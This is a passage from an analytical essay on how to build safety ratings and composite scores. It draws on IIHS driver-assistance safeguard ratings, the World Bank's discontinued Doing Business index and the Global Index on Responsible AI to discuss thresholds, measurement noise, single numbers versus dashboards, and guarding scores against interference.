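| Safety features | Requires a seat belt, automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning or prevention | 10 / 30 / 50 |

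A system with up to 9 demerits is rated good overall, 10 to 29 acceptable, 30 to 49 marginal, and 50 or more poor. The total is a weighted sum, so a good result in one area can still partly offset a poor one in another, but there are no bonus points. A system is rated poor overall, whatever its total, if it gets a poor result on safety features, doesn't monitor the driver at all, or never gives an alert.

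A carmaker loses nothing by leaving out a risky function. A system that can't change lanes by itself gets a good rating for lane changes, and one that never resumes automatically after a stop gets a good rating for that too. This is a simple way to credit a decision not to deploy. By contrast, IIHS reports that the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports planned to award points for partial automation if a car also had adequate driver monitoring. That condition would keep the worst systems from earning points, but a car without automation would earn none either. This is fine for a rating that includes convenience, but not for a pure safety score.

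IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) reports that, of 14 systems, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. The totals below add up the demerits for the category ratings in IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards*.

| System | Driver monitoring | Safety features | Total demerits | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexus Teammate | Marginal | Good | 21 | Acceptable |
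| Nissan ProPILOT Assist with Navi-link | Marginal | Acceptable | 45 | Marginal |
| GM Super Cruise | Poor | Good | 46 | Marginal |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist 2.0 | Poor | Good | 50 | Poor |
| Ford BlueCruise | Acceptable | Poor | 73 | Poor |
| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Beta) | Poor | Poor | 110 | Poor |

IIHS expected rapid improvement, partly because carmakers could fix some faults with software updates. But in January 2026 its list still had the same 14 systems, and its news page for May to October listed no new ratings of this kind. The Tesla results are for software that predates a recall in December 2023, so they're poor evidence about Tesla's current cars.

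The ratings don't depend on how many cars a company sells or how far people drive them, so growth alone can't raise a rating. For the same reason, the ratings can't show that total harm is increasing. They also don't establish that cars with better safeguards crash less, which would require crash data for the rated systems.

### Noise, cliffs and large operators

A minimum can depend too much on one unlucky measurement. Suppose a firm deserves 70 points on each of ten indicators, but each measurement has a typical error of 5 points. The lowest of the ten will average about 62 because of measurement error alone. Adding more indicators would lower it further.

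IIHS has a similar problem because it runs most tests three times and uses the worst result. If a system gives the right alert 95% of the time, it has an 86% chance of passing all three trials, but only a 60% chance of passing ten. The number of trials therefore has to be the same for every system. There is still good reason to use the worst result, since an alert that fails one time in twenty is a weakness. With enough trials, the score's builder could estimate the failure rate and set a limit on that instead.

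With gates and fixed bands, a small difference in score can change the rating. Nissan's ProPILOT Assist 2.0 was rated poor with 50 demerits and GM's Super Cruise marginal with 46, which exaggerates the difference between them. Nissan's system and Tesla's Full Self-Driving got the same rating, although they are 60 demerits apart. Publishing the totals would help, as would an "unclear" result for organisations whose uncertainty range includes the limit.

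A cliff can also be useful because it gives companies a strong reason to fix the most important problem. If Ford brought BlueCruise's safety features up to a good rating, the system's total would fall from 73 to 23 and its overall rating would improve from poor to acceptable. Builders can raise a gate once most organisations pass it. IIHS added a tougher front crash prevention test to its 2026 award criteria after more than 70% of the 2025 models it evaluated had done well on that test.

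The strongest objection is that limits on total harm can punish large but careful operators. Waymo's cars have had about 182 injury crashes, so a limit of 20 per company would count against a service that probably prevents hundreds of injuries. A careless company could also escape the limit by splitting into ten companies, each with its own allowance.

One answer is to apply the limit to net harm wherever someone has measured the baseline. Waymo would easily pass. Another is to set one limit for the whole market. If 200 incidents a year are tolerable across 100 million tasks, every provider has to stay below 2 per million, whatever its size. A company then gains nothing by splitting up, and the limit still tightens as the market grows. But a small company would face a stricter limit because its competitors had expanded, which it could reasonably call unfair. The alternatives are to let total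 harm grow with the market or to allow newcomers a higher incident rate.

### One number or a dashboard

Ravallion prefers a "dashboard" of figures that are kept separate rather than added up. In his example, a government could help a household that has a low income but good public services by giving it money, and one that has a decent income but poor services by improving those services. If the government looks only at a combined poverty index, it may send each household the wrong kind of help. Similarly, two AI firms with the same safety score may need different remedies if one makes too many mistakes per task and the other is growing faster than it can improve.

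He also argues that combining figures can hide poor performance, and that anyone who wants to act on an index must first separate it into its components. He would keep composite scores, but thinks they need much clearer warnings about their trade-offs and uncertainty.

The usual reply is that people want one number. On the website of its Doing Business index, which ranked countries by how easy it was to run a business there, the World Bank argued that politicians and journalists easily understand a single ranking, so it "creates pressure to reform". The ranking did create pressure in one case Ravallion describes, in which a president ordered a minister to improve their country's rank quickly. The minister picked the key indicators, passed a few simple laws and raised the rank considerably, but he admitted that the changes were unlikely to do much for the country's development.

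The story supports both sides, since the ranking prompted action, but the wrong kind. A dashboard might not have prevented this, because the minister could have picked easy indicators from it too. A dashboard also can't stop other people from making rankings. If a builder publishes ten figures and no summary, a journalist may choose the most flattering or alarming one as the headline.

For AI safety, a reasonable compromise is to publish the full panel with a headline such as "within the limit", "unclear" or "over the limit". The headline is often enough for a buyer to rule out a supplier. Readers who want a ranking could choose their own weights, as visitors to the OECD's Better Life Index website can. This makes it obvious that the ranking depends on a judgement about what matters.

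### Who may influence a score

Doing Business also shows that a sound formula isn't enough if powerful people can change the data. The index ranked 183 countries using information from about 8,000 local experts. Even ordinary corrections could change the rankings substantially. According to Ravallion, a World Bank evaluation found 2,200 changes to the data first posted in 2007, which moved 48 countries by ten places or more.

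The World Bank discontinued the index in September 2021, after the law firm WilmerHale investigated irregularities in the data. The investigators found that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers, while the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. China ranked 78th and would have ranked 85th without the changes. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role.

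AI raters could face the same pressure if they sell advice to the companies they rate or depend on them for funding or data. A score's builder can make interference harder by setting the method before seeing the results, recording who asked for each later change and why, and letting outsiders recalculate the scores. People who sell services to rated companies should have no say over those companies' data.

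The Global Index on Responsible AI has several of these protections. Its researchers had to give public evidence for their decisions, reviewers' comments and revisions are on record, and governments had no say in whether the index covered them. But its funders include the governments of Britain and Canada, which rank 7th and 25th. There is no sign that either government influenced its rank, and anyone can check using the public data and scoring script.
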